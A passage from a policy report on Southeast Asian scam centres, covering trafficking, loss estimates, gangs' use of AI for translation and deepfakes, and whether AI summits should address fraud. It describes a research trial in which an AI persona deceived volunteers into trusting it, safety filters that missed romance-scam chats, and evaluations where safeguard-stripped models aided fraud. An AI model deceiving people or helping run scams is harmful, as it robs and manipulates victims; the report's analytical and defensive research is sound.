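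The false job offers reach people all over the world. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), found victims from at least 66 countries, as reported by UN News (2026). Five months later, UNODC put the number at 80 or more countries and territories, according to Koroleva's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (2026). The counts come from different agencies, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean that recruiters had widened their reach.

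The size of the workforce is uncertain. Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a UN research institute's review of crime trends, gives an estimate of 300,000 people. Lucente describes many of them as trafficking victims in one passage and all of them as victims in another. The Standard's *Scam losses in Asian regions up to 114 bn in 2025* noted that some scammers work willingly, but the share who are captives is unknown.

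Survivors who were held captive described torture, sexual abuse, forced abortions and solitary confinement, according to the UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details grave abuses against those trafficked into scam centres* (2026). Managers threaten workers who miss their quotas and keep them in debt by charging inflated prices for basic goods. One insider told Gressel and colleagues about a bill for "breathing seaside air".

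Scam work resembles call-centre work. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that survivors drew and figures that its personnel staff confirmed. They found that 87% of the staff looked for victims and won their trust. The other 13% were managers and specialists, who took over to get the money and also ran the laundering and the technology. The paper's summary applies the 87% to scam labour in general, although the staffing data come from this one division.

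Scammers first write to large numbers of strangers and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They write to the rest every day under an invented identity, following a training manual. Once a victim trusts them, a senior colleague introduces a fake investment, often lets the victim withdraw a little money so it seems genuine, and then presses for larger sums. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, as well as a relationship with someone they believed cared about them.

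The gangs then have to hide the money's origin, and they can hire other criminals to do it. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's regional representative, compared the arrangement to "corporate franchising", with specialised departments for laundering money, trafficking people and harvesting data. UNODC identifies casinos and cryptocurrency as major drivers of underground banking in the region. Lucente points especially to stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Criminals often move them through private wallets that no bank or exchange supervises.

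A compound with hundreds of workers is hard to hide, so its managers also need protection. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that managers obtained it from local authorities. Some survivors told the UN that police had threatened them and extorted money, and that border officials had helped recruiters. UNODC called corruption the "primary enabler" of technology-driven organised crime in the region. Monitors cited by DW say the civil war in Myanmar has made it easy for gangs to set up in fortified compounds.

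### Why the loss estimates differ

Published estimates range widely, from $18 billion to $442 billion a year, mostly because they cover different things. UNODC and the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, an international anti-fraud group, estimate what victims lose, while the US Institute of Peace, an American research institution, estimated what the criminal networks take.

| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Where | Origin |
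|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18–37 billion | 2023 | Victims' losses to scams | Victims in East and Southeast Asia | UNODC |
| $43.8 billion | Yearly | Revenue of scam operations | Operations in the Mekong region, victims anywhere | Cited by the UN human rights office |
| $64 billion | Yearly, as of late 2023 | Money stolen by online gambling and scam networks | Worldwide | US Institute of Peace |
| $88.3–114.1 billion | 2025 | Victims' losses to scams | Victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand | UNODC |
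| $136.5 billion | The year before November 2026 | Victims' losses to scams | Asia | Global Anti-Scam Alliance |
| $442 billion | 2025 | Losses to fraud and scams | Worldwide | Global Anti-Scam Alliance |

The losses of victims in a region only partly overlap with the revenue of scam networks based there. If a gang in Myanmar defrauds a pensioner in Texas, the money belongs in the $43.8 billion Mekong revenue figure but not in either of UNODC's loss estimates, because the victim lives outside the region they cover. If a Japanese gang defrauds a pensioner in Osaka, the loss belongs in UNODC's estimates but not in the Mekong figure. Adding these figures together, or subtracting one from another to find a trend, would therefore be misleading.

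The older UNODC estimate (UNODC, 2024) is a range, but people usually quote only the top of it, $37 billion. They also change what it describes. The estimate covered scams generally, but INTERPOL's *Asia and South Pacific Cyber Threat Assessment Report 2025/2026* attributes the $37 billion to romance baiting in one place, which is too narrow, and calls it "regional cybercrime losses" in another, which is too broad.

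The $64 billion figure has also changed meaning as people have repeated it. Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* gives it as a conservative estimate, as of the end of 2023, of the money stolen each year by networks that run illegal online gambling as well as scams. Lucente, writing in 2026, presents the same amount as the current yearly revenue of scam operations alone.

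UNODC's estimate for 2025 is at least three times its estimate for 2023, as The Standard reported. That holds for both ends of the range. The 2025 figure also includes Australia and New Zealand, but they have only about 33 million people between them, so they are unlikely to explain most of the increase. A change in UNODC's method or better reporting by victims could explain some of it.

The 2025 figure covers "scam offences" of all kinds, according to *UN warns South-East Asia's organised crime networks now global, tech‑driven*, a long account of the UNODC report in the Kenyan outlet The Eastleigh Voice. It therefore includes fraud by people with no connection to a compound, and the share caused by scam centres is unknown. DW, reporting on a statement by the UN's migration agency, gave only the top figure of $114 billion and attributed all of those losses to scam centres.

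The highest figure for the region is the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's $136.5 billion, which CNA's *Scam losses across Asia estimated at US$136.5b in past year* (2026) reported in November. "Asia" would normally include India and its neighbours, which UNODC leaves out. Unlike the police, the alliance usually asks samples of people what they have lost and scales up their answers to whole populations. A survey can pick up losses that victims never reported, but a few people who claim very large losses can greatly raise the total.

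The worldwide figure of $442 billion comes from the same alliance, as INTERPOL acknowledged at a fraud summit in March 2026. In its fraud assessment, INTERPOL called the figure "one estimate" and warned about under-reporting, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*. News reports tend to omit this caution, and readers can mistake two organisations quoting the same number for two separate findings.

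Official records are too sparse to answer the question. INTERPOL surveyed police in 18 countries of Asia and the South Pacific for an assessment published in June 2026, covering January 2024 to March 2025. A third of the countries reported more than 10,000 online scam cases. Half reported losses above $10,000, an amount a single victim could lose, and several reported more than $100 million. Cybercrime made up over 30% of recorded crime in somewhat more than half of the countries that answered, though INTERPOL's press release (INTERPOL, 2026) gave that figure for crime "across the region".

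Tracing cryptocurrency gives another partial estimate. Gressel and colleagues cite research that found more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency was laundered through accounts linked to scams over four years, or roughly $19 billion a year. This method relies on actual transactions, but it misses bank transfers, cash and any account that investigators have not yet connected to a scam.

The low end of UNODC's 2025 range is probably the safest estimate of recent losses in the region. Even that exceeds the yearly economic output of several countries in the area.

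### What the gangs use AI for

Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they asked said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. The researchers classed a use as routine if at least three quarters of these insiders described it, and as emerging if fewer than 35% did.

| Use of AI | How common | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Routine | A worker can write to victims in languages the worker does not know |
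| Polishing messages | Routine | A rough draft can sound like an educated professional |
| Drafting replies from the chat so far | Routine | A worker with little skill or experience can keep a conversation going |
| Altered faces in short video calls | Routine | A victim who asks for proof sees the person in the photographs |
| Varied opening messages | Emerging | The messages look less like a mass mailing |
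| Help with several chats at once | Emerging | One worker can handle more victims |

Translation may be the most important of these because it widens the pool of victims. Insiders mentioned Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Before such tools, a gang had to find workers who could write convincing Portuguese to defraud people in Brazil. The emerging uses could matter more because they change how many people one worker can deceive.

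AI also helps scam networks recruit. Stephanie Baroud, an analyst in INTERPOL's human trafficking unit, told Bloomberg that fake job advertisements used to contain mistakes that warned people off, but that criminals can now produce realistic ones within seconds. More convincing advertisements harm both the people who answer them and the people those recruits are then forced to defraud.

Cloned voices and altered video have caused some of the largest single losses. According to INTERPOL's assessment, an employee in Hong Kong transferred $25 million in February 2024 after a video call with what appeared to be the company's executives. In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore almost lost about $499,000 in a similar way. Both attacks targeted companies, which can lose far more in one transfer than most individuals can. Julia Dickson, a researcher at CSIS, told Bloomberg that scammers also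 imitate the voices of people's children and grandchildren to ask for money.

INTERPOL also repeats a UNODC finding that mentions of deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) rose by 600% between February and June 2024 on criminal forums and messaging channels popular in Southeast Asia. This shows growing interest but is a poor measure of use, because advertisements for the tools and questions about them would also count as mentions.

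### A trial of AI-run conversations

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could win people's trust over several days. They recruited volunteers from a university community and related networks for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for seven days, believing both were human. One was an AI system that the researchers had built with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two leading models of the time, and designed to text like a person. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told all the volunteers the truth afterwards.

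On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). Volunteers also gave the AI higher scores for overall trust, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). The AI's lead was clearest for emotional trust and a sense of connection, but its lead on reliability and on trust in online settings was not statistically significant. Volunteers generally sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI, and one called its company "almost addictive".

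The trial was small and had some weaknesses. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 10 left before the end, so the results describe only the 22 who were willing to continue. Most had university degrees. The human partners were recruited from a university and had six hours of training, and the researchers think real scammers would have done better. The human partners recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, so some volunteers may have just wanted the AI's app more. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

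Even so, the trial is good evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 could keep up a false identity for a week and win trust at least as well as people with a little training. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so a gang would not need frontier AI for this work.

The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the filters detected none of them. Such filters look for threats, hate speech or sexual content, while a romance scam consists largely of kind and attentive messages. The harm becomes visible only over a long period, or to someone who can see that one customer is courting dozens of people. The AI company's records of how people use their accounts are therefore more useful than a filter that checks each conversation separately.

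### Does the trade depend on AI?

None of this evidence establishes AI's uplift to fraud, meaning how much more an offender can do with AI than without it. Lucente found no systematic and comparable evidence on the subject. Reports mostly follow striking individual cases, and the police and victims' services do not collect data that would show when a criminal used AI. The International AI Safety Report 2026 similarly judged that the use of AI in scams and fraud is well documented, but that data on how common and serious it is remain limited.

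Two much-quoted figures do not establish how much harm AI adds. INTERPOL (2026) stated that fraud with AI is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. But large, well-run gangs are more likely to buy AI tools than small ones, and would probably earn more than small ones even without them. Comparing the same gangs before and after they adopted the tools would be more convincing. INTERPOL also found that AI enables up to 55% of cybercrime in Africa, according to Small Wars Journal's *Interpol Releases Report on AI Cybercrime in Africa* (2026). "Enables" could mean that a crime was impossible without AI or only that somebody used a chatbot to correct an email.

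There is a strong case that AI is not decisive. Gressel and colleagues found that language models became the gangs' main writing tool only in 2024. The estimates of $64 billion stolen worldwide and up to $37 billion lost in East and Southeast Asia are both for 2023, so the trade was already enormous before that change. It grew through trafficked labour, training manuals and corrupt protection, and it still uses all of them.

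The gangs' recruitment supports the same view. Neal Jetton, who leads INTERPOL's cybercrime work, told Bloomberg that he had seen no fall in trafficking because of AI. DW reported in 2026 that the UN's migration agency had found a sharp rise in trafficking into scam centres. UNODC has found job advertisements aimed at speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian and English. Insiders said they already used ChatGPT to write to victims in Spanish, French and Italian. If translation tools were good enough for the whole job, the gangs would have little reason to recruit speakers of these languages. They may need these speakers for telephone calls, or for the final stage, when the most money is at risk.

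But continued trafficking is not strong evidence that AI adds little harm. If AI lets each worker deceive more people, each worker becomes more valuable, and a gang may want more of them. UNODC's loss estimates at least tripled between 2023 and 2025, when, according to the insiders, ChatGPT became a standard tool. AI, new compounds, more recruits and better laundering services may each have caused some of that growth, but the available data are not enough to separate their effects.

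Cost is another reason the gangs have kept their workers. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to AI models through a programming interface, which automation would require. Those interviews ended in 2025, and prices may have changed since. Cost also may not remain the main consideration. Dividing the $43.8 billion in yearly revenue by 300,000 workers gives about $146,000 per worker. Both numbers are uncertain, but if the result is roughly right, a gang would care more about whether workers or AI bring in more money than about which costs less.

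Scams are only partly automated so far. Gressel and colleagues heard reports that gangs had used language models to automate the first contact with victims, and saw growing automation in early trust-building. They heard of no gang that had automated all of the trust-building stage or an entire scam. All the insiders said that senior staff handled the final stage, because a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

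Police and UN officials expect this to change as gangs adopt agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. UNODC expects criminals to use it to find victims, run the conversations, and steal and launder cryptocurrency. INTERPOL went further in March 2026, stating that such systems can already plan and carry out complete fraud campaigns. That claim is about what the technology can do and does not show that scam centres are using it on a large scale.

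Jetton expects automation to reduce the gangs' need for "worker bees" over time, though they will still need recruiters, engineers and people to handle the money. If that happens, fewer people might become captives, but more might lose their savings. The police would also find the gangs harder to stop, since a few people with computers in an ordinary flat attract much less attention than a guarded compound.

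### The spread to other regions

Scam centres have spread beyond Southeast Asia. According to UNODC, gangs under pressure from the police have moved from countries such as Myanmar and Laos to Timor-Leste, Pacific island states and parts of Africa. UNODC calls this search for weakly governed places "jurisdiction shopping". *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*, published by Scoop in April 2025, describes an earlier stage of the expansion. Lucente cites research that found Asian-led operations in Africa, Latin America, South Asia and the Pacific. Some countries have no large compounds but are used to launder the money or supply services.

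INTERPOL has seen more scam centres in the Americas, Africa and the Middle East. Baroud told Bloomberg that some have Asian connections, while local groups run others. The locally run centres suggest that criminals elsewhere have copied the business, which would be harder to reverse than a few gangs relocating. INTERPOL's survey of African countries found scam centres in 72% of them. It put losses from cybercrime there at $484 million, more than double the 2024 figure. That is far below the Asian estimates, but under-reporting and different methods could account for much of the gap.

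AI probably makes this spread easier, because translation tools and ready-made scripts let a new centre start with fewer skilled people. Criminals in Latin America have also started using cloned voices for extortion, according to Lucente. But UNODC attributes the moves to police pressure in one place and weak government in another, and gangs would have had both reasons to move without AI. The spread is therefore better evidence of the business's adaptability than of AI's effect on it.

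### How the police use AI against scams

Police forces in Asia and the South Pacific also use AI. INTERPOL's assessment describes deepfake detectors that forces have developed with universities, tools that identify phishing websites and online scams, and software that searches social media for signs of fraud. The tools that find phishing websites could be especially useful, since removing a site protects everyone who would otherwise have visited it.

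Scams are harder to detect in private conversations, where most of a romance scam takes place. The police usually learn of a romance scam only when the victim comes forward, often after the money has gone. In INTERPOL's survey, many forces also reported gaps in forensic tools, training and technical staff. A force without investigators who can trace cryptocurrency will gain little from software that flags more suspicious accounts.

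## Why has fraud had little place at the summits, and should it have more?

No government appears to have explained why the summit declarations leave out fraud, so the reasons have to be inferred from the hosts' published plans, who attended, and where governments discussed fraud instead. The best-documented reason is that Britain designed the first summit around the most capable AI systems and left most other risks to existing bodies. But that narrow scope cannot explain Paris or New Delhi, where the hosts set much wider agendas and the declarations still didn't mention fraud.

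| Possible explanation | Evidence | Summits it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| A scope limited to the most capable systems | Direct | Bletchley, and Seoul in part |
| The host's other priorities | Direct | All four |
| AI companies' priorities | Inference | All four |
| Absence of the worst-affected countries | Direct for the absences, inference for their effect | Bletchley and Seoul |
| A belief that fraud belongs to the police and banks | Direct for separate British work on fraud, inference for the belief | Mainly Bletchley |
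| Reluctance to embarrass governments accused of tolerating scam centres | Inference | Paris and New Delhi |
| No strong advocates on either side of the dispute over present and future harms | Inference | All four |

### Scope and priorities

The UK government's introduction to the Bletchley summit limited the agenda to misuse of frontier AI and loss of control over it. The government's examples of misuse were biological attacks, cyberattacks, dangerous technologies and interference with critical systems. It considered misinformation, bias and mass automation "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own policies. Fraud is on neither list, although it is plainly a form of misuse, because officials were thinking of harm on a scale that could include loss of life.

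In its recommendations for the summit, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, stated more explicitly that only risks largely specific to frontier models were in scope. Fraud does not qualify, because criminals ran enormous scams before they had language models and can now run them with older models.

British officials knew that AI would help fraudsters. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* listed fraud and scams among the digital risks most likely to appear by 2025, and rated those risks highest in impact. A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak also named fraud among the dangers in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). Britain therefore chose its summit's subject by how severe and new a danger might be, rather than by how soon it was likely to arrive.

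Critics suspected that AI companies had influenced this choice. In July 2023, four of these companies had defined frontier models as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Andrew Strait, then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called "frontier model" a moving target that left existing models out of regulation. His objection applies less to the British definition, which included the best existing models, but it is relevant to fraud, which does not require the newest models.

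The companies had opportunities to influence the hosts. The second day of each summit has usually been spent on closed-door talks between governments and industry, according to Deshmukh and colleagues at the AI Now Institute. This access does not show that any company wanted fraud left out. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the firms that signed an industry accord against scams in March 2026, so they are willing to discuss the subject elsewhere.

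The hosts' own priorities are consistent with fraud's small place at all four summits, but they explain rather little. France and India could both have covered scams under their themes on trust. Greater interest in other subjects would have been enough to keep fraud in the background, even if neither host meant to exclude it.

### Absent countries, separate meetings and embarrassment

The presence of the worst-affected countries at the summits has made no visible difference. Several Southeast Asian governments endorsed each text, including Cambodia and Myanmar in New Delhi, yet none of the texts mentioned fraud. Perhaps these governments never raised it, or raised it too late in the drafting.

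"Worst-affected" is also ambiguous. It could mean the countries that house the scam centres or the countries where people lose money, many of which are richer and have been prominent at the summits. Ee and Kraprayoon cite an estimate that Americans lost $3.5 billion in 2023 to criminal networks in Southeast Asia. Fraud made up about 40% of estimated crime in Britain when it hosted the first summit. Governments of countries with many victims therefore attended the summits, and one of them was in charge of the first summit's agenda.

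The British figure comes from *Fraud and AI*, a speech that Tom Tugendhat, then the security minister, gave in London on the eve of the Bletchley summit. His plans for dealing with fraud relied on channels other than the summit. Britain would host a separate fraud summit in March 2024 for ministers, police and intelligence agencies. A new law would make social media companies act against fraudulent advertising, and the government had already agreed anti-fraud charters with banks and telephone companies.

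This is direct evidence that Britain handled fraud separately, but not that it thought AI developers had no part in the problem. Tugendhat asked how to build AI models "that are resilient to criminal intent" and called this one of three questions in line with the AI summit's aims. He worried that AI would let a lone criminal run scams on the scale of an organised gang. At least one minister saw fraud as partly a question of AI safety, even though his government was organising a separate meeting on fraud.

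The last explanation in this group is diplomatic embarrassment. A host that wants every possible endorsement has little reason to raise the accusations that officials in the region protect scam centres. The nearest evidence is in Manantan's *The AI Paradox*, a paper in the 2026 security outlook of the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific, a regional network of research institutes. The paper lists "divergent political will" among the obstacles to Southeast Asian cooperation against scams.

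But Manantan was writing about police work and information sharing, not AI summits. The explanation also cannot apply to Bletchley or Seoul, since Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos endorsed nothing at either summit. And governments can condemn fraud without naming a country. The three countries belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which adopted a declaration against cybercrime and online scams in 2025, so at the New Delhi summit they would probably have accepted a sentence condemning fraud.

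### The dispute over present and future harms

The Bletchley summit's narrow scope was controversial from the start. In a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day, Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity and demanded global action (Harris, 2023, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*). But she objected to reserving the word "existential" for such threats. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his health plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

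She asked the same question about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, a father wrongly jailed because of biased facial recognition, and a democracy flooded with disinformation. She concluded that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. She did not ask governments to give up work on severe risks, and she announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same speech.

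Harris used "existential" to describe the ruin of one person's life, while the people she was answering used it to describe a threat to humanity's survival. Although her examples don't show that the two are equally bad, they show that a danger can be very serious for the person it affects without threatening everyone. That is a fair reply to anyone who would define AI safety only by the largest possible disaster.

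Deepak P. (2024) went further in *AI Safety*, arguing that governments and companies had promoted a shallow idea of safety that could make harmful systems look respectable. If an AI system rejects a job applicant for reasons connected with race or gender and gives no explanation, the applicant can't see the harm, so the system may still pass as safe. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* was more favourable, describing the summit as a substantive contribution to global governance that had put long-term risks at the front of the debate.

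Fraud may have been missing from the summits partly because neither side in this dispute made it a priority. Deepak P. was concerned with hidden harm from systems that companies and public bodies choose to use, whereas scams are crimes whose victims usually find out eventually. Harris did not mention fraud, although a pensioner losing their life savings would have suited her argument very well. Deshmukh and colleagues also left it out of their examples of neglected present harms. Those who focused on severe risks were looking for mass casualties or loss of control. This explanation is an inference, but it fits all four summits, including the two whose hosts had moved away from severe risks.

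### The case for more attention

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, Ee and Kraprayoon published the fullest argument for bringing the region's problems into AI safety work. They work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and take the risks of frontier AI seriously. They complain that governments and companies discuss these risks without knowing enough about the places where criminals will exploit them.

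They begin with uplift, arguing that a realistic estimate should consider how particular groups work and what limits them. Their example is the gangs that run the region's scam centres. Such details can raise or lower the estimate. A gang that already holds hundreds of workers by force gains little from software that replaces cheap labour, but it may gain a lot from good translation. A test designed around a lone amateur would miss both effects.

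The same tool can do more damage in many Southeast Asian countries because they have fewer cybersecurity resources than countries in North America and Europe. Ee and Kraprayoon want companies to adapt defensive AI to local problems such as scams, make it work in the region's working languages, and offer it at prices its governments can afford.

Language gives Southeast Asian countries their best argument for why everyone else should care. An offender anywhere can use a language in which a model's safeguards are weak, so a weakness in Thai or Khmer is a weakness in the product everywhere it is sold. A developer in California therefore has a practical reason to pay for testing in Khmer, even if it has few customers in Cambodia. Developers in the region have already done some of the work, including Typhoon2-Safety, a filter for text generated in Thai.

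Ee and Kraprayoon were more cautious about automation. They described misuse of language models at the time as "human-operated first and machine-supported second", and cited a proof of concept in which AI agents completed scams from start to finish only 36% of the time. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the danger they expected is closer now.

Their proposals are mostly addressed to AI safety institutes and companies. The institutes should work with Singapore's institute and other regional experts, and their tests of hacking and persuasion should reflect "the creativity and constraints" of organised criminals in the region. Companies should test their safeguards in Southeast Asian languages. Western governments and AI firms should help with computing power and researcher exchanges. None of this strictly requires a summit, but a summit could speed it up because the companies and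 the institutes' governments all attend.

Manantan's paper, written a year later, asks for more from AI companies and wants their contributions to be measurable. It proposes three duties:

- strict identity checks for customers who connect their own software to a model
- a standard way to report and deal with abuse
- publication of combined figures on the scam activity that companies detect

The figures would be the most useful of these, because they would provide some of the missing evidence on how much fraud involves AI. Manantan doubts that companies will volunteer them, because the companies are becoming less transparent. In one transparency index of leading developers, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

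Identity checks would have a more limited effect. They would do little about the main current use of AI in the compounds, because scam workers mostly use ChatGPT without the kind of connection the checks would cover. The checks might slow automation, which needs that connection, unless the gangs switched to models they could download and run themselves.

### The case for a narrow scope

Velasco and colleagues give the main argument against widening the summits. They write that a clear scope helps avoid duplicating other bodies' work, attracts participants and makes progress easier. Their example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which they say succeeded partly because of its clear scope.

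They considered widening the summits to cover general problems of cybersecurity, manipulated content and misinformation, and saw two dangers. First, different people would have to attend, because a meeting about advanced AI can concentrate on a small group of developers, while these broader problems involve many more technology companies. Second, the summits could inherit older disputes, such as the one over social media, a danger they also saw in the Paris agenda. They also questioned whether all these problems need coordination at this level.

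Both dangers apply to fraud. A serious discussion of scams would have to include banks, telephone companies, social networks and cryptocurrency exchanges. It would soon raise questions such as who should compensate victims and whether platforms are responsible for the advertisements they carry. Governments disagree on these questions, and AI developers have little to contribute to them.

The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is less convincing. That treaty restricts particular chemicals, which stay the same from year to year, but what counts as "advanced AI" changes constantly, so a danger can drop out of scope without becoming any smaller.

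A related argument is that if ministers have two days a year for AI, they should spend them on dangers that nobody else is discussing, especially those that could be irreversible. Fraud has several forums of its own, including the British summit of 2024 and a UN and INTERPOL summit in Vienna in March 2026, whereas the most capable AI systems had only the AI summits. A country can also recover from even a very bad year of scams, but it may not recover from an engineered pandemic.

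This argument is strong for the Bletchley summit as Britain designed it, but much weaker for the later summits, because it assumes that the time saved by leaving out fraud goes to severe risks. The declarations agreed in Paris and New Delhi name neither fraud nor any catastrophic danger, and India made room for seven themes. Time spent on fraud there would have come from subjects such as skills, science and access to computing power, most of which also have other forums.

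### Can the same methods cover both?

Governments can test for both fraud and severe risks, and Britain's AI Security Institute already works on both. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, in partnership with the Home Office, when the government renamed it in February 2025, as Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT. It lists criminal misuse alongside cyber, chemical and biological risks and autonomous systems.

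The institute has also used one method across these subjects. *Long-Form Tasks* (Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink) described a way to measure how well a model can guide someone through complicated laboratory work, such as genetically modifying a petunia. The model writes detailed instructions, and a second AI system scores them against a marking guide written by experts. The institute later adapted this approach to fraud.

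*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The scenarios involved three kinds of offender: a lone criminal without technical skills, one with them, and an organised group. Each test put 12 successive requests to the model, covering six stages of the crime from planning to expansion. Some versions stated the criminal purpose openly, and others disguised it as research or training. Experts from the police and government checked the scenarios and helped write the marking guide, which ran from 1 for a refusal to 6 for a tool that could carry out the task almost alone.

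The models gave limited help. Across more than 20,000 answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 for material an offender could use, meaning the model refused or offered only generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning the material was ready to use. That share rose to 22.5% for models altered to remove their safeguards. Disguised requests also produced more usable material than open ones.

These results support both sides of the argument. They show that governments can measure how much AI models help with fraud in much the same way as they measure help with dangerous science. But the AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* found that larger and newer models were not consistently more helpful to criminals. Safeguards mattered most, and the worst results came from altered models that anyone can download. This supports Velasco and colleagues' view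 that such crime is not specifically a problem of advanced AI. A summit confined to the newest models would therefore miss much of the danger.

The low scores do not prove that AI adds little to fraud. Mai and colleagues measured whether a model supplied useful criminal information, which scam gangs already have in training manuals. The gangs' workers use AI mainly for translation and conversation, and models often help with these because each request looks innocent. The study also left out cloned voices and fake video.

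The study also doesn't fully answer Ee and Kraprayoon's request to start from real offenders. The type of offender made very little difference to the scores, but the researchers graded the model's answers, not what a gang with 300 workers could do with them. Measuring that would require a study of people working with and without AI.

Such studies are expensive. Pencharz and colleagues call them the gold standard, but they can take weeks, which is too slow to repeat for every new model. Automated tests are cheap to run once they exist, but the automatic marker can score answers too high. When human experts checked a sample of the petunia answers it had passed, they marked down more than 70%. The marking guides are expensive because they need several rounds of work by specialists, and little of that work carries over to a new subject. Adding fraud would therefore require time from police specialists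 and, for Southeast Asia, from people who know the local languages and the gangs' methods. These are mostly different people from the biologists who write tests for weapons risks, so the two kinds of work compete more for money and computing power than for expertise.

The main drawbacks of giving fraud a place at the summits are that it would take up ministers' time and that advocates for other harms would reasonably ask for a place too. A host could limit these drawbacks by taking up only the part of the problem that AI developers control, and leaving stolen money, trafficking and police raids to other meetings. Companies could promise to test their safeguards in the languages that scam centres use, and to publish how many accounts they close for fraud. Both promises would fit alongside the Seoul commitments without bringing in banks or reopening the argument over social media. They would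 not cover the altered models that gave criminals the most help in the British tests, because developers cannot see what people do with a model once they have downloaded it.

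## Which other international meetings deal with scams and cybercrime?

Other international meetings cover the subjects that the AI summits leave out, such as stolen money, trafficking and police raids. Southeast Asian leaders agreed their first text on trafficking and online scams in May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit. By November 2026, the United States and China had joined them in a statement devoted to the problem. Most of these texts are voluntary, like the AI declarations, and governments have rarely used them to ask anything of AI developers.

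### ASEAN keeps scams and AI apart

The leaders of ASEAN, which now includes all eleven countries of Southeast Asia, adopted the 2023 declaration in Labuan Bajo, Indonesia. Free Malaysia Today's *Asean pledges crackdown on traffickers, online scams* (2023) called it ASEAN's first declaration on the danger of traffickers' cyber scams. The leaders treated scams as a form of trafficking because they were mainly concerned about job seekers lured through social media.

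In January 2025, ASEAN's digital ministers devoted the first three of the fourteen points in the *Bangkok Digital Declaration* (2025) to scams. They asked a working group on online scams to draft regional policy recommendations, cooperate on enforcement against cross-border gangs, and coordinate with online platforms and banking authorities. Points five to seven cover AI and give a second working group, on AI governance, a wider role that includes safety. The ministers did not mention that gangs use AI, or ask the AI group to consider fraud. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, thought they had also given too little consideration to using AI against scams.

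Eight months later, the ministers responsible for transnational crime adopted a more detailed declaration (ASEAN, 2025). They agreed to set up points of contact, such as national anti-scam centres, to exchange information and quickly trace, seize and freeze stolen money. Speed matters because a gang can move money abroad long before an ordinary request for legal help arrives. The ministers also planned joint investigations, campaigns against "hot spots", and support for "victims of forced fraud", people whom gangs force to run scams.

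The ministers said they wanted to work with online services, banks, internet and telephone companies, cybersecurity firms and cryptocurrency businesses. They did not mention AI or AI developers. Many of their promises apply only as far as each country's law allows, and none has a deadline. But they told a standing committee of senior officials to monitor and review what governments do, whereas the governments at Bletchley did not assign anyone that task.

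Digital ministers met again in Hanoi in January 2026 and again dealt with the two subjects separately. They endorsed a guide to anti-scam policies that tailors its advice to each country's readiness. The guide also introduces a "traceback" system for finding where in the region a scam began, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Endorses New Guidelines at 2026 Digital Ministers Meeting* (2026). The council links the guide to work on international scam calls and text messages. The traceback system would probably help less with romance scams, which take place largely in private chats.

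In ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), ministers promised to strengthen "collective safety efforts" on AI, partly through an ASEAN AI Safety Network. This network could become important for dealing with scams. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian member of the international network of AI institutes, so a regional body may be the only place where Cambodia or Laos can take part in testing models in their own languages. The ministers also wanted to set up "sandboxes", or controlled test environments, for "regional challenges". Fraud would fit that description well, but somebody would have to propose it.

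Google, a large AI developer, already takes part in the region's anti-scam work as a donor. In April 2026 the ASEAN Foundation launched Scam Ready ASEAN with $5 million from Google's charitable arm, according to Manila Bulletin's *ASEAN Foundation launches 'Scam Ready ASEAN' in response to rising online scams* (2026). The programme aims to help three million people resist scams, at less than two dollars per person. It teaches possible victims to protect themselves and does not require Google to change its AI models.

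### The Manila statements of November 2026

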